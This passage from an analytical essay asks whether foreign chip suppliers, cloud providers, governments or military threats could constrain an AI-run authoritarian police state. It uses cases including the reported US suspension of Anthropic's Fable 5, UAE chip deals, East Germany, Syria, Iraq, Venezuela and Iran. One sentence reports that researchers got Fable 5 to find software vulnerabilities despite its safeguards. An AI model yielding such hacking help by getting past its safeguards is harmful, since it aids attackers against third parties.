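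Amodei has since described chip controls as one of several policies that keep options open, and conceded that they "are not enough". They also have to last, because a cut-off would take perhaps two decades to affect a well-stocked police force. Over that time, several American presidents, the governments of at least three allied countries and the shareholders of Nvidia and ASML would have reasons to want sales resumed.

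## Foreign AI models, data centres and protectors, and whose interests they serve

A regime that has bought its chips can keep running them for years after sales stop. Most governments would find it easier to rent, paying an AI company for access to its model, a cloud provider for servers and contractors to keep everything working. Any of these suppliers could stop providing its service.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models. Epoch AI's figures by location add up to slightly less. Nearly all the leading models come from the same two countries, and few others are likely to catch up because the cost of training one rises by a factor of two to three and a half every year. A ruler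 almost anywhere else who wanted an automated state would have to get much of the technology from American or Chinese firms, which must obey their own governments.

### What a supplier can withdraw

| What the supplier stops | When it starts to hurt | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's servers | Within hours | Switch to another supplier, or to a model it runs itself |
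| Rented computing power | Within hours if the provider closes the account | Rent elsewhere or buy hardware, though it may lose files |
| Software updates | After months, as faults and security holes pile up | Keep running the old version |
| Maintenance and spare parts | After months or years | Strip parts from broken machines |
| Sales of new chips | For policing, probably after a decade or more | Use up its stock |

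Nobody has measured how long an automated police force would work without updates or repairs, so those two entries are guesses.

Governments don't always cut off cloud customers as quickly as they could. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 on renting out computing power abroad covers customers based in any country under a US arms embargo. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that data centres already serving such customers on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence, so those customers have until mid-February 2027 to copy their files and look for other servers.

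A customer without such a warning could lose its files for good. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the United Arab Emirates. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of them. Iran caused the damage, and Amazon presumably did all it could to repair it. A secret police that kept the only copy of its files on a foreign company's servers could lose them as abruptly if the company closed its account.

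### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

The letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. They were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

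Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, the Miami Herald reported. He was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein also found the facts murky at the time. He thought the government's legal authority was plausible (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

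On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

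So a government can cut off worldwide access to a model in one evening with a letter. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, who warned that a country which relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Rasser, a security analyst, argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and therefore falls back on emergency controls and private pressure.

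The episode is much weaker evidence about how a police state would cope. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its other models would keep working, so a customer could move to a slightly older one the same night. Some businesses that had built the new models into their work had to stop in the middle of a task. But the outage lasted less than three weeks, and nobody was trying to bring a customer down.

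The United States was worried about attacks on computer systems, and its order cut off both British hospitals and Chinese spies. How foreign governments treated their own people played no part in the order, the stated reasons for it or the conditions for lifting it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A ruler who worries about being cut off from foreign AI can use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Once the model is on his own computers, it keeps working whatever the developer or its government decides. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once others have the file, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a regime that already has the file, the obvious chokepoint is the hardware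 needed to run it.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' terms. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

- On a simulated attack against a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5.
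- It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten.
- On 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on 20 of them.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March that the best public models of early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, Kimi K3 was roughly half a year behind.

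Half a year matters a great deal to a hacker looking for undiscovered flaws, but it should matter much less to a police force that reads messages. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long. That makes 15 billion tokens a day, or about 174,000 a second. If an Nvidia H100 chip can process 5,000 tokens a second with a mid-sized open model, 35 chips could process all the messages. If this estimate is ten times too low, the police need 350 chips, which is less than half the number at which the new American rule on rented computing power starts to apply.

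Video takes far more computing power, and the best open models need more hardware just to load. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each, one copy fills the memory of about 18 H100 GPUs, which is still a small purchase for a state.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its firms' future models. A regime would then keep the copies it had, but they would fall behind newer models elsewhere. Like losing access to new chips, this would weaken the regime abroad long before it did at home.

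The Fable order also gave customers a reason to leave, and a supplier that often uses its veto will have fewer customers to use it on. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the order pushed European and Asian buyers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no country can suddenly ban. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects a similar shift. Something similar happened with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still have denied the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, together spending tens of billions of dollars.

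Exported surveillance systems give the supplier another kind of power. The seller delivers cameras, servers and recognition software, and the buyer's police run them on their own premises. Iran has bought the Russian face-recognition program FindFace. It has also bought filtering and surveillance equipment from Huawei, Hikvision and other Chinese companies, according to research cited in Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that authoritarian governments keep such systems off the internet, so nobody abroad can switch them off.

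A foreign supplier can still refuse to repair or extend a camera network it has sold. Up to 80 per cent of the cameras in use in Russia in 2024 came from China under Russian brand names, according to Global Voices. By May 2026 Russia had connected only about 7 per cent of its 15 million cameras to AI, The Insider reports. China could probably slow the growth of that network easily, but turning off the existing cameras would be much harder. China also has little reason to object to how the police use the cameras, since it sold them for surveillance.

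### What the United States asked of the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, wants to become a world centre for AI and depends on American chips to do it. Four sets of terms are public. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) contains the original agreement of May 2025. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* describes a meeting of officials in March 2026. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes an American export rule from July. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes a declaration that the Emirates signed in November with the United States and several other countries.

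| Date | What the Emirates get | What they give or accept |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A 1-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt site | "Robust" US security standards, investment in the United States, a joint working group, and efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" |
| March 2026 | Continued access to American chips | Proof that they comply with security rules, alignment on export controls, and a renewed pledge to invest $1.4 trillion |
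| July 2026 | Advanced chips without a licence for the state-backed companies G42 and Core42, and for eight American companies in the country | The two Emirati companies lose this status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win renewal |
| November 2026 | A part in the joint effort to protect AI supply chains | A commitment to guard sensitive technology against theft or transfer to hostile states |

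None of this concerns how the Emirates treat the people who live there. The closest phrase, about responsible deployment, sets no standard that anyone could check. The issue was already well known. In July 2024, ten months before the agreement, an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of government critics. American officials may have raised such cases in private, but voters can't hold a government to conditions that aren't public.

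*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the American government explained in the July rule why it favoured the Emirates, citing decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, the country's "key role" in the war with Iran that began that February, its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of investment there. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) had similarly presented the original deals as investment and access to markets.

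Even the security conditions may have weakened once Washington needed an ally in the war. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* argues that the July rule dropped the safeguards officials had promised, despite the Gulf states' record of mass surveillance and technology leaks. It adds that the American government will have less influence over the use of powerful models once they run on Emirati soil. But the April 2027 expiry date is still a threat, and it comes with a demand that a foreign company become American. Experts in export law told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen a rule ask for this and did not know what it would take to comply.

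If G42 came under American ownership, Washington would have some say over the company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans. It could in principle use that influence to stop the Emirati police from misusing the company's machines, but none of the published terms suggests that it intends to.

### East Germany, 1989

Foreign states had power of this kind over their clients long before AI. The Soviet Union had protected the communist government of East Germany since its foundation, and in 1953 it sent tanks to crush an uprising there. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in the country in 1989. That protection came to an end in several steps:

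1. From 1982 the Soviet Union cut its deliveries of cheap oil by about a tenth. East Germany was already deep in debt to the West, and in 1983 it needed a West German bank loan of a billion marks.
2. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, told Eastern Europe's rulers that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system.
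3. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans. Tens of thousands left that way, and Moscow did not stop it.
4. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, though some militiamen had refused to turn up. Local party leaders could get no clear order from Berlin and held their men back, while the Soviet garrison stayed in its barracks.
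5. On 18 October the party leadership removed its chief, Erich Honecker. On 9 November a muddled announcement about travel sent crowds to the Berlin Wall, and Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one of the crossings, opened the gate without orders.

Foreign governments removed the protection, but East Germans in uniform and in the party decided what happened next. If Honecker had had loyal machines in Leipzig, he could have ordered a crackdown himself, and it would not have depended on militiamen turning up or local officials acting. It is uncertain whether he would have given the order, but his government had publicly approved of the killing of protesters in Beijing that June.

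Gorbachev's policy in 1989 was mostly to do nothing. It worked because the East German government had counted on him to act. If Honecker's police had instead run on AI models in a Soviet data centre, doing nothing would have kept the police working. Gorbachev would have had to order technicians to switch off an ally's police while crowds were in the streets, a much harder decision than leaving troops in their barracks.

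A foreign supplier's power over an automated regime depends on how it arranges the service. A permanent service continues until someone stops it, while a licence like G42's ends unless someone renews it. A supplier who wanted a veto would be wise to insist on short licences, and a ruler who foresaw this would refuse them.

Gorbachev's reasons also had more to do with the Soviet Union than with East Germany. He believed that nations should choose for themselves, but he also had a failing economy and wanted better relations with the West. East Germans benefited because their interests happened to match his. For decades, his predecessors had used the same power to keep the East German regime in place.

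### Syria, 2011 to 2024

In 2011 President Bashar al-Assad of Syria ordered his army to suppress mass protests, and soldiers began to desert. Within a few years desertion, defection and casualties had cut the army to perhaps half its former size, and in July 2015 Assad publicly admitted that it was short of men. Iran had been helping him make up for the losses with money, fuel and fighters, many of them from the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and that September Russia began bombing his opponents.

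These foreign forces are the closest precedent for rented machines. Most of them had few ties to the Syrians they were fighting, and they did not desert when Syrian soldiers did. They kept Assad in power, but they took their orders from Tehran, Beirut and Moscow.

Assad's protectors did once force him to change his conduct. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia then pressed Assad to give up his declared chemical weapons, and international inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Russia had real influence over Assad, since he gave way within weeks on a matter he cared about. It used that influence to avoid an American attack on its ally, but did not ask him to stop bombing cities with ordinary explosives, and in 2015 it joined the bombing. After another sarin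 attack in April 2017, Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the investigation that had blamed Assad's government.

By the autumn of 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. Syrian rebels attacked on 27 November, and Aleppo, the country's second city, fell within days. Russia launched some air strikes, but Iran began to pull its people out. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for his soldiers, but many were already leaving their posts and changing into civilian clothes. He fled to Moscow on 8 December, 11 days after the offensive began.

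An automated army would also have been weaker without Assad's protectors, since it would have lost Russian aircraft and, before long, Iranian fuel. But when a regime falls in 11 days, it is usually because its soldiers expect it to fall and stop fighting rather than die for a lost cause. Machines would not stop fighting for that reason, so the rebels would have had to destroy them or wait for them to run down, and a lightly armed force might not have been able to do either.

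Russia and Iran supported Assad through thirteen years of torture, sieges and gas attacks. They abandoned him when they had more pressing uses for their forces, not because of what he did to Syrians.

### The supplier's price

A supplier can therefore limit a ruler, and in Syria one did so even during a war. What it will use this power for depends on what it loses by using it. Suppose a supplier ends the relationship when

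w × H > V

where H is the harm the ruler does, w is the weight the supplier gives to that harm, and V is what the relationship is worth to it. Take V as 10. If the ruler leaks the supplier's secrets, a harm of 12 that it counts in full, it cuts him off. If he does 100 units of harm to his own people and the supplier counts this at a twentieth, that comes to 5, and it carries on. He could double the harm before reaching the supplier's limit.

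The ruler can also raise the limit. If he doubles V to 20 by offering bases, investment or help in a war, he can do up to 400 units of harm to his people before the supplier cuts him off. The Emirates' $1.4 trillion pledge and their help against Iran look very much like such offers, whatever the motives behind them.

A supplier's veto is even weaker when the ruler can switch to a rival, because the first supplier then loses the relationship without helping anyone. The Emirates already host 11 Chinese "smart city" projects, which combine city services with surveillance, according to Global Voices.

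In selectorate terms, a ruler who rents AI from abroad depends again on a small winning coalition. A foreign government that can switch off the police is a supporter the ruler can't easily replace, and it would want private benefits in the form of investment, bases, oil or diplomatic votes. Unlike Bangladesh's generals, its officials would almost certainly have no relatives among the protesters.

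### Whether voters would make suppliers care

Democratic governments answer to voters, who sometimes care a good deal about foreign prisoners and could raise w in the formula. This is the best reason to hope that dependence on a democracy would protect the people of an automated autocracy, and there is evidence for it.

In 1986, after a long public campaign, the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to impose sanctions on South Africa over apartheid. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, the face-recognition company SenseTime and other Chinese organisations for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The Emirati terms contain no comparable provision on surveillance technology and the treatment of a population.

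Companies can also respond to public pressure. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month, after protests that included its own employees, Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services. According to the newspaper, the unit had by then moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft acted quickly over the surveillance of a population, but its decision probably did little to stop it.

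Anthropic has tried to use its terms to limit what the US government can do with its models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal battle to keep the Department of War from using the models for "all lawful purposes", including mass domestic surveillance and fully automated killing. The company was trying to protect Americans from their own elected government, and the government fought back in court. It would be surprising if the same government insisted on stricter limits for a foreign ally's police.

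Pressure on allies and valued clients has generally been weak. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, both houses of Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions. American law makes part of Egypt's $1.3 billion in yearly military aid depend on human rights, but the Biden administration released all of it in September 2024, when it needed Egypt's help with talks over the war in Gaza. The Xinjiang restrictions fit this pattern because they hit a rival's companies during a trade war. They also did not stop Hikvision from selling abroad, and it is among Iran's suppliers.

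Voters seem to have had more effect when no rival was competing for the client. The political scientist Thad Dunning found in 2004 that foreign aid was associated with small improvements in democracy in African countries between 1987 and 1997, but not between 1975 and 1986. He argues that Western donors could not credibly threaten to withhold aid while the Soviet Union was ready to replace them. China could now replace Western suppliers of AI in the same way, and an open-weight model can partly replace them without any government's help.

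Some of the successes also depended on people inside the country. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who compared 35 regimes after the Cold War, found that Western pressure worked best where a country had dense ties to the West. Many business people, officials and students there stood to lose from isolation, so they had reason to oppose a ruler who caused it. In South Africa, white business leaders and eventually white voters came to want a settlement. An automated autocrat could ignore such people, so Western voters could influence him only through the supplier's veto.

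Outsiders would also have to know what was happening. Campaigns against foreign governments have often grown out of pictures of police beating or shooting a crowd. Global Voices argues that AI makes repression faster and less visible, because a state that can identify people afterwards no longer needs to use force in public. If people stay at home because they fear a camera would recognise them, there is no violence to photograph.

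## Military threats, invasion and nuclear deterrence

Moscow could help bring down Honecker by keeping its soldiers in their barracks, because he had counted on them to save him. Most states would have no such leverage over an automated autocracy, but a strong state could threaten it with war. It might do so to stop the ruler from attacking a neighbour, to change how he treats his own people, or to remove him. Threats work much better for preventing an attack than for removing a ruler.

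### Why some demands are harder to win by threat

In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, threats meant to prevent an action, from compellence, threats meant to force a change. A ruler can give in to a deterrent threat by doing nothing and claim that he never planned an attack, but giving in to a compellent threat means publicly undoing something.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. It also lists other scholars' explanations of why compellence seems to be harder than deterrence. The state making the threat has to move first, so its target may doubt that it will. Giving in is humiliating and may invite further demands, and people tend to resist a loss more than they pursue a gain. Sechser adds that some threats may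 be insincere. On one view, the Bush administration meant to invade Iraq in 2003 whatever Saddam Hussein replied, and a ruler who suspects this gains nothing by complying.

All of this would apply to an automated autocrat too. A ruler gives way, roughly, when

D < p × L

where D is what the demand would cost him, L is what he would lose in a war, and p is how likely he thinks it is that the war will come and go badly for him. Suppose he values staying in power at 100 and puts p at 30 per cent. Defiance then costs him 30 on average, and he should accept any demand that costs less. The costs below are invented.

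| Demand | Cost to a ruler who needs his people | Cost to an automated autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Call off an attack on a neighbour | 10 | 10 |
| Hand back a province he has seized | 25 | 20 |
| Free political prisoners and let the opposition organise | 60 | 15 |
| Step down | 100 | 100 |

An automated autocrat would risk much less than other dictators by letting an opposition organise, so in principle he should be easier to pressure into freeing political prisoners. But few governments would go to war over another country's prisoners. If he put the risk of war at 5 per cent, his expected loss from refusing would be small, and he would keep them locked up. Even if he did free them, he could quickly arrest them again once other governments had lost interest.

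Threats almost never persuade a ruler to step down. By complying, he would certainly lose the same power that a war only puts at risk, so no probability of defeat is high enough to make complying worthwhile. In March 2003 President Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and they stayed.

Safe exile can make a ruler more willing to give up power. If a comfortable life abroad is worth 40 to him, he loses 60 by leaving, and he should go once he thinks defeat is more than 60 per cent likely. General Raoul Cédras, who ran Haiti, agreed to give up power in September 1994 when American paratroopers were already in the air, and he moved to Panama. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Rulers who know of Taylor's case may be less willing to trust an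 offer of exile.

Automation would probably make a dictator less willing to accept exile. A dictator who relies on soldiers can see defeat becoming almost certain as units desert, as Assad could in 2024. A ruler with machines would have more reason to think he could hold out.

### What has followed when foreigners removed a government

If threats can't persuade a ruler to go, another state may remove him by force, which political scientists call foreign-imposed regime change. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) compiles the cases from the past two centuries. There were about 120 between 1816 and 2011, and the United States carried out nearly a third of them, according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*. Downes found that regime change made civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and did not make conflict between the intervening and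 target states less likely.

More than 40 per cent of states where foreigners overthrew the government had a civil war within ten years, Downes wrote in an earlier article, which Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reproduces in part. That figure exaggerates the effect of intervention, because foreigners mostly overthrow governments in poor, weak states, which have more civil wars anyway. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, also thought Downes could have been more selective about the cases in his statistics. The figure leaves out failed attempts, and most of the 64 covert American attempts at regime change that the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted during the Cold War did fail.

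Downes gives two main reasons why successful removals go wrong (Responsible Statecraft, *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, 2021). The first is that the defeated army breaks up and its soldiers take their weapons home, where some start an insurgency. The second is that the new leader has to please both his own people and the foreigners who installed him. If he pleases the foreigners, his people may overthrow him, and if he pleases his people, he loses his foreign protector.

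Automation might ease the first problem. Robots without a commander don't flee and regroup, although people could seize them, and abandoned armed machines would be dangerous in themselves. The second problem would disappear, but in a way that harms the population. A new leader who inherited a working machine police would no longer need to please his people, so he could serve only his foreign sponsor, or nobody once he had learned to run the machines himself. Foreigners who wanted to free the population would have to dismantle the machines or put them under some shared control, not just replace the leader.

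Foreign-imposed regime change also rarely leads to democracy. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes examined 70 cases from the twentieth century. Even interventions that sponsored elections had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and socially homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same two scholars, reports that on average countries saw little democratic improvement compared with similar ones where foreigners had not intervened. Interventions by democracies did no better than interventions by dictatorships. Removing a leader but leaving his institutions in place was the least promising method.

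Japan and West Germany after 1945 are the famous successes of imposing democracy by force. Both were industrial countries, and the Allies had destroyed their armies and occupied them for years. Monten and Downes describe the paradox that the states easiest to topple are the least likely to become democracies afterwards. An automated autocracy would probably be rich and industrial but very hard to topple. It is also doubtful that its wealth would help democracy as Japan's did, because rich countries have usually had millions of educated workers whom the state needed. A country made rich by robots could have no such workers.

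States that intervene abroad don't reliably get what they want. Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improves them.

### Removing an apparatus: Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003 and reached the centre of Baghdad in three weeks. Much of Saddam's army went home without fighting. In May Paul Bremer, the American administrator, formally dissolved the army and the interior ministry, though Downes stresses that the army had already fallen apart. Former soldiers then joined an insurgency against the occupiers.

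The Iraq War destroyed both Saddam Hussein and his apparatus. According to the Belfer Center brief, it killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and it cost the United States over $4.5 trillion. By the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, Iraq was barely more democratic after nearly a decade than it had been before the war.

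The quick victory depended on Iraqi soldiers being unwilling to die for Saddam. Suppose an army has 10,000 units and its soldiers give up when only 7,000 are left. If the invader destroys 1,000 a month and the regime replaces 500, the army collapses after six months. An army of machines that fights until nothing is left lasts 20 months, and the invader has to destroy 20,000 units instead of 6,000. Invading an automated autocracy could therefore be much harder than the two sides' weapons would suggest, and the outcome would depend heavily on how fast each side could build replacements.

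### Removing a leader: Venezuela in 2026

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim leader within 72 hours, according to The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026). ACLED's *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives* reports that no American died in the raid and that Rodríguez began restoring relations with Washington and passing reforms that suited it. In April an American airline resumed flights to Caracas after a seven-year gap, with a US energy official among the first passengers.

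In Venezuela, Rodríguez's 180-day interim mandate expired on 3 July, shortly after an earthquake had killed more than 2,500 people, and it was unclear what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). At the end of October she was still in office. She promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date, saying that a sequence of objectives mattered more than the calendar, as reported in MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). She presented her years inside the old system as a qualification for changing it. The US State Department expects her to leave the presidency vacant in 2027.

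María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, who returned to the country four days before Rodríguez's speech, is more hopeful. *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026), in la diaria, quotes her as saying that the transition is irreversible and that the American raid opened the way to it. She could be right, and ten months is too short to judge. So far the case fits Downes and Monten's least promising type, in which the leader is removed but the institutions remain.

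The raid did more for the United States. The US government had asked Rodríguez for cooperation she could give without losing office, and she knew the threat was real because she had just seen it carried out on her predecessor. In the terms used earlier, D was modest and p was high.

A similar raid on an automated autocrat would first have to get past guards that don't sleep or take bribes. If it succeeded, the result would depend on whom the machines obeyed next, and nobody knows how such a regime would arrange its succession. A ruler afraid of rivals might let nobody else hold the controls, so his capture could leave the police machines idle or still carrying out his last orders. But if he had named a successor, that person would inherit an intact apparatus without having to win over any generals. The successor might cooperate readily with foreign governments, while little might change for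 the population.

### Bombing from the air: Iran in 2026

In January 2026 the Iranian regime put down nationwide protests, killing at least 6,000 people, according to Prieur's *Regime Change in Iran, Underpants Gnomes, and the Phase II Problem* (2026). On 28 February American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." The Washington Institute's *Let Iran Defeat Itself* reports that within days his administration was backing away from talk of regime change, and that he later suggested that killing the leaders had already achieved it.

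There was no uprising. Clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor on 8 March. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* reports that he had still not appeared in public at the end of November, although officials insist he is alive and in charge. In practice, six senior men, most of them present or former commanders, make the big decisions together, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. The economy shrank by 10 per cent in a year, and an American blockade cut oil exports to about a sixth of their pre-war level. The regime has nevertheless executed nearly 700 people this year, and the head of the Basij, a volunteer militia that polices the population, has handed out rifles to loyalists.

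Prieur, a former American intelligence official, argues that the planners never worked out how bombing would lead to a revolution. As in Bangladesh, the security forces would have had to change sides or stand aside, and bombing gave them no reason to. The Revolutionary Guards and the Basij are largely volunteers whose careers, subsidies and privileges depend on the regime, and they have put down protests since 1999. Conscripts, who have friends and relatives in the crowd, are much more likely to refuse to put down protests. He also notes that the Iranian regime has rules for replacing its leaders, whereas Libya's was built around Gaddafi and so collapsed with him.

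War may have helped Iran's regime at home. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2003) argued that foreign threats let dictators pose as defenders of the nation and call their opponents foreign agents. In Iran, the war strengthened patriotic feeling, and unrest now ranks lower among the regime's worries.

Removing the leader did not remove the ruling apparatus in Venezuela or Iran. Venezuela's started to cooperate with Washington, while Iran's became more militarised and more willing to escalate. They probably diverged partly because of what Washington asked for. Trump's demands on Iran would have reversed its whole security policy, and he had publicly invited Iranians to overthrow their rulers.

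Bombing could destroy machines but could not make them change sides, so Prieur's missing step would still be missing in an automated autocracy. Destroying a few large data centres and power plants would stop a police force that depends on them, whereas a militia recruited through thousands of mosques does not depend on any one building. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed how exposed such buildings are. An air campaign against an automated autocracy would thus work like Pape's economic warfare, without needing anyone to rebel.

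The ruler could prepare for this by putting processors in the robots and hiding small computers around the country. On the earlier estimate, 35 to 350 chips could read every message in a country of 10 million, and 350 chips fit in a basement. Iran has already delegated authority so that its forces can keep firing missiles if senior commanders die, and software could follow such instructions at least as well as people could. Bombing would still damage the population's power and water systems, which the ruler could repair for his machines first.

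### Nuclear weapons as protection for a regime

Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2026, and neither did Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 or Venezuela. Rulers have noticed that no state has ever invaded a nuclear-armed country to overthrow its government.

Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In March 2011, when he faced an armed revolt and threatened the rebel city of Benghazi, NATO countries began bombing his forces. According to War on the Rocks, the operation started as a humanitarian intervention and turned into regime change. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. North Korea had tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and has kept building weapons since. The Stockholm research institute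 SIPRI put the country's arsenal at about 50 warheads in 2025.

The comparison between Libya and North Korea is less clear-cut than North Korea suggests. Gaddafi gave up unassembled equipment when he was still years away from a bomb, and nobody knows whether he would have had one by 2011. North Korea survived for half a century without nuclear weapons. It had a treaty with China and enough artillery within range of Seoul that the Clinton administration, which considered bombing its reactor in 1994, expected an attack to start a terrible war. The bomb gave the Kim family additional protection, and perhaps a way to survive if China ever stopped supporting them.

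Nuclear weapons protect a ruler against foreign armies but do little to protect him from his own people. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of warheads. A ruler with both nuclear weapons and automated police would have little to fear from an invasion or an uprising. Foreign governments could still deter him from attacking other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades. But threatening war over his treatment of prisoners would risk nuclear war. His own threat to use nuclear weapons would be believable if foreign troops were closing in on his palace, because he would be about to lose power anyway.

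Some analysts think that advanced AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. AI could speed this up by sifting satellite and sonar data for mobile launchers and submarines. It might also help an attacker disable the computers that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that a country a few years ahead in superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival before it could retaliate.

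The main reply is that the attack would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability q, and the chances are independent, at least one of n launchers survives with probability

1 − qⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of hitting each launcher would still face a 39 per cent chance of losing a city to an arsenal of 50. Because it couldn't rehearse the attack, it could not be sure whether the true figure was 99 per cent or 90. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and added that the threatened state would respond by building more weapons and hiding them better. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, has argued that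 AI would also help the defender use decoys and false signals to mislead the software that looks for launchers.

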